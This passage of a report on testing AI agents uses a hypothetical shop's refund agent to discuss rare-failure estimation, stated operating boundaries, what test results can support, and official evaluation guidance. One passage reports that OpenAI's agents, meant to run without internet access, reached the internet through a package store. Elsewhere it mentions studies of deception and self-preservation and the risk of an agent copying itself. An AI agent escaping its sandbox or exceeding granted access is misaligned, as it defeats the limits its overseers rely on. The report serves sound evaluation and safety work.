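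The estimate is much less certain for ordinary refunds. Each has a weight of 1.99, so a single failure among them would raise the overall estimate from 0.05% to about 0.25%. Although none of the 500 ordinary runs failed, the rule of three implies that their true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Oversampling therefore helps developers measure a danger they already suspect but does little to rule out others. It also requires knowing how common timeouts are, which the shop could learn from shadow running or random replays.

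Angell and colleagues apply the same correction to a model's answers instead of the situations it faces. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling to produce matching estimates. With 500 answers, it could measure probabilities of about one in 10,000. A direct sample of that size would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

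The correction works on average only if the altered sampling can produce every kind of failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which searches for the inputs where failures concentrate, states this condition and mixes in ordinary samples to keep any one weight from becoming too large. Even when this condition holds, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that a batch of practical size can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces.

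These methods are harder to apply to agents. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from small models whose internals they could access. For conversations, they propose simulating the user and multiplying the weights from every turn. If the weight at each of 20 turns were either 2 or ½, the final weights could range from about a millionth to a million, and a few heavily weighted runs would determine the result.

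Other researchers leave the model unaltered. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often models, including two frontier models, give excessively long or repetitive answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) groups partly written answers and devotes more samples to the promising ones. A replica that can save its state might let developers branch an agent's run in a similar way. But *Weighted Ensemble Sampling* describes the whole field as at an early stage, and developers should not yet expect a reliable estimate of one-in-a-million failures in long agent tasks.

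### Extrapolating to unseen failures

A set of tests may contain near misses even when it contains no failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these to forecast the worst case in a much larger deployment:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
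3. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line, ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one query in *n* should exceed, where *n* is the number of queries in deployment.

The table gives an invented example. The developers can measure the first two rows with 1,000 queries. They estimate the rest from the line, which adds 0.5 to the score each time the query becomes ten times rarer.

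| Riskiest query in | Score | Probability of the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Measured |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, including smaller test sets, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve.

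With a tenfold margin of error, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, so the method is better for identifying which risks need attention than for certifying that a risk is below a limit. The study covered single answers and multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and similar conduct. It did not test agents carrying out tasks, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match its behaviour in an open-ended task.

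Later tests have been less favourable. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used toxic prompts from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, to measure how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all 11 models they tried. They note that the forecast can be wrong if the highest scores do not lie on a straight line, or if the test set lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in deployment.

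Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrate the second problem with an agent that crosses a grid. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps, so a test set of 96 layouts usually has none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 has about three. A line fitted to the other layouts doesn't describe the ones with many traps. They built this experiment to make the forecast fail, so it shows how the error arises but not how common it is.

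To address this, they train the model until its worst cases follow the line. In the grid experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and reduced the worst losses, but they trained only small models. They also warn that training on a risk score can make it a worse measure, because the score may fall without the model becoming safer.

Angell and colleagues report that their estimates accurately forecast worst-case risk. But they divided their 7,725 paraphrases at random into a test set and a simulated deployment, so most of the "unseen" requests were close variants of requests in the test set. Forecasting risk for these is easier than forecasting it for new kinds of requests.

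*Amplify, Locate, Estimate* instead makes a model more prone to failure by a known amount, measures the failure rate, and extrapolates linearly to estimate the original model's rate. The same failures also give an importance-sampling estimate. Because the two estimates rest on different assumptions, a large gap between them suggests that at least one is wrong. Close agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, since both could miss a failure that the amplified model rarely produces.

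For the refund agent, near misses might be scenarios in which the agent pays twice in one of every 50 runs. The shop could use them to forecast the worst of many similar scenarios. But if no test includes a lost payment reply, the forecast will only cover cases in which replies arrive. Forecasts from replays have the same weakness when customers' requests change, even though OpenAI's had a median error of only a factor of 1.5.

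### A stated boundary for the agent

Developers of automated vehicles deal with the unlimited variety of situations on the road by stating an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself. For example, a manufacturer might limit a system to driving on motorways below a certain speed, in daylight and dry weather. If it starts to snow, the vehicle has to hand control to a driver or come to a safe stop. Approval covers only the conditions within that domain.

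A similar boundary would make the shop's coverage figures easier to interpret, because readers would know what the lists should include. The shop could approve its agent, with a named model, prompt and set of tools, for refunds in euros of up to €50 on orders less than 90 days old. Everything else would go to an employee. The developers would then test typical cases inside the boundary, cases at its edge, such as a refund of exactly €50, and cases just outside it, which the agent should hand over.

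Ordinary software can enforce limits on amounts, dates and tools, and many companies already restrict their agents this way. A dependable rule for "customers who are not trying to manipulate the agent" is harder to write, because the agent may have to recognise manipulation to detect that it has left its domain. A vehicle faces a similar problem with fog or ice, but it can measure visibility and grip more directly than an agent can measure a customer's intentions.

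An agent can also change the conditions it runs under. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work without internet access, but they found a way to reach the internet through the package store. A boundary for an agent therefore has to limit its permissions as well as describe its surroundings, and developers have to test whether those limits hold.

An agent may behave differently after a change of model or prompt, even in conditions it used to handle well. The shop should therefore approve only the version it tested, and repeat at least the tests near the boundary after each change.

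### Which claim a result supports

A replica test can provide strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that score 62 and 58. If both models used the same harness, tools and budget, the difference supports a claim about the models under those conditions. If each model had its own harness, the difference supports a claim about the complete systems. To support a claim that a model or system is robust, testers must test it under several conditions that they named in advance.

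They also respond to the objection that sandboxes sacrifice realism. They concede that a sandbox may leave out some of what happens in deployment, but argue that a fair comparison needs only matched conditions and that controlled and live tests provide complementary evidence. They recommend stating the test conditions with any claim based on the result.

This is a good defence of comparisons, but it doesn't establish that a ranking will hold with real customers or that an agent's failure rate in the sandbox will match its rate in the shop. Those claims need more support:

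| Claim | What the shop has to show |
|---|---|
| The agent can pay twice | One genuine failure that the replica did not cause |
| Agent A pays twice less often than agent B in these tests | Matched conditions and enough runs |
| The agent pays twice in fewer than 1% of real refunds | A representative sample, a reliable grader and similar behaviour in deployment |
| The agent will never pay twice | More than any finite number of runs can show |

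*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of validity that correspond to the conditions for the third claim. Construct validity means a test measures what it is supposed to, such as duplicate payments rather than failed database writes. Content validity means the test covers the full range of what the claim describes. External validity means the findings hold outside the test.

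Uuk and colleagues applied these standards to 19 studies of properties that might lead to a loss of control over AI, including deception and self-preservation. None achieved high external validity. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025 and the ratings involved judgement, so this result doesn't measure how poorly current tests predict behaviour. They also argue that responsible research may limit how realistic a test of the most dangerous behaviour can be. For example, nobody should let an agent try to copy itself across the public internet to see whether it can.

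A shop can safely reproduce double refunds, so it can compare results from its replica with those from shadow running and a small release, then use the differences to judge how far to trust the remaining tests. For dangers that testers cannot safely reproduce, the argument that the agent is safe has to rely more on limited permissions and monitoring than on a record of clean runs.

### What official guidance asks testers to report

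Official guidance increasingly includes these questions, although much of it is voluntary, in draft or written mainly for tests of models. In July 2026, nine countries and the European Union issued joint guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises testers to do the following:

- define what they are measuring and state what the test leaves out;
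- explain why the chosen tasks are relevant to real applications;
- consider how much of the range of relevant tasks a benchmark covers, and whether its format reflects the intended use;
- make the prompts, style of interaction and complexity of tasks as close to real use as is practical;
- validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample;
- record each change they make to the test and its effect on the results.

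The Network's document does not cover tests of agents, although the Network thinks many of the practices apply to them. The document's advice on coverage and realism sets no minimum for either, so a tester could follow it with a narrow or artificial test, as long as they reported the test's limits clearly.

According to the Network, an appendix to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result comes from what the testers meant to study and not from a fault in the test.

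The United States has taken a voluntary approach. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that covers agent systems as well as language models. The draft's three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting results. In August, NIST released a draft method for organisations that want to build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes this method as a four-stage process that also applies to agents. Such a method would suit the shop better than a public benchmark, since no public benchmark includes the shop's customers, policies and software.

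In January 2026, Singapore's communications and media regulator, IMDA, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which says that an agent's ability to update a database or make a payment is both useful and risky. IMDA was still writing its guidelines for testing agentic applications at the time, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from MDDI, the ministry responsible for digital policy.

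Zhu and colleagues propose a more detailed minimum for agent tests. They want reports to identify what was under test, which parts were fixed or varied, the versions of the software and grader, the limits on time and retries, and the uncertainty in the result. Combined with the Network's advice on scope, a report on the refund agent might contain:

- **Agent:** the model, prompt, harness and tool permissions, with version numbers.
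- **Boundary:** refunds of up to €50 in euros, on orders less than 90 days old.
- **Sample:** 300 different scenarios drawn at random from recent requests within the boundary, with one run each, and a separate set of 200 runs with planted faults.
- **Coverage:** all 12 kinds of request and six of the eight known payment faults, with the two missing faults named.
- **Realism:** which services were copies, mocks or simulators, how their behaviour differed from the real ones in direct comparisons, and any realism win rate, with the judge identified.
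- **Result:** no double refunds in the random sample, for an upper bound of about 1%, and a separate failure count for each planted fault.
- **Exclusions:** disputed charges, other currencies and deliberate fraud by customers.
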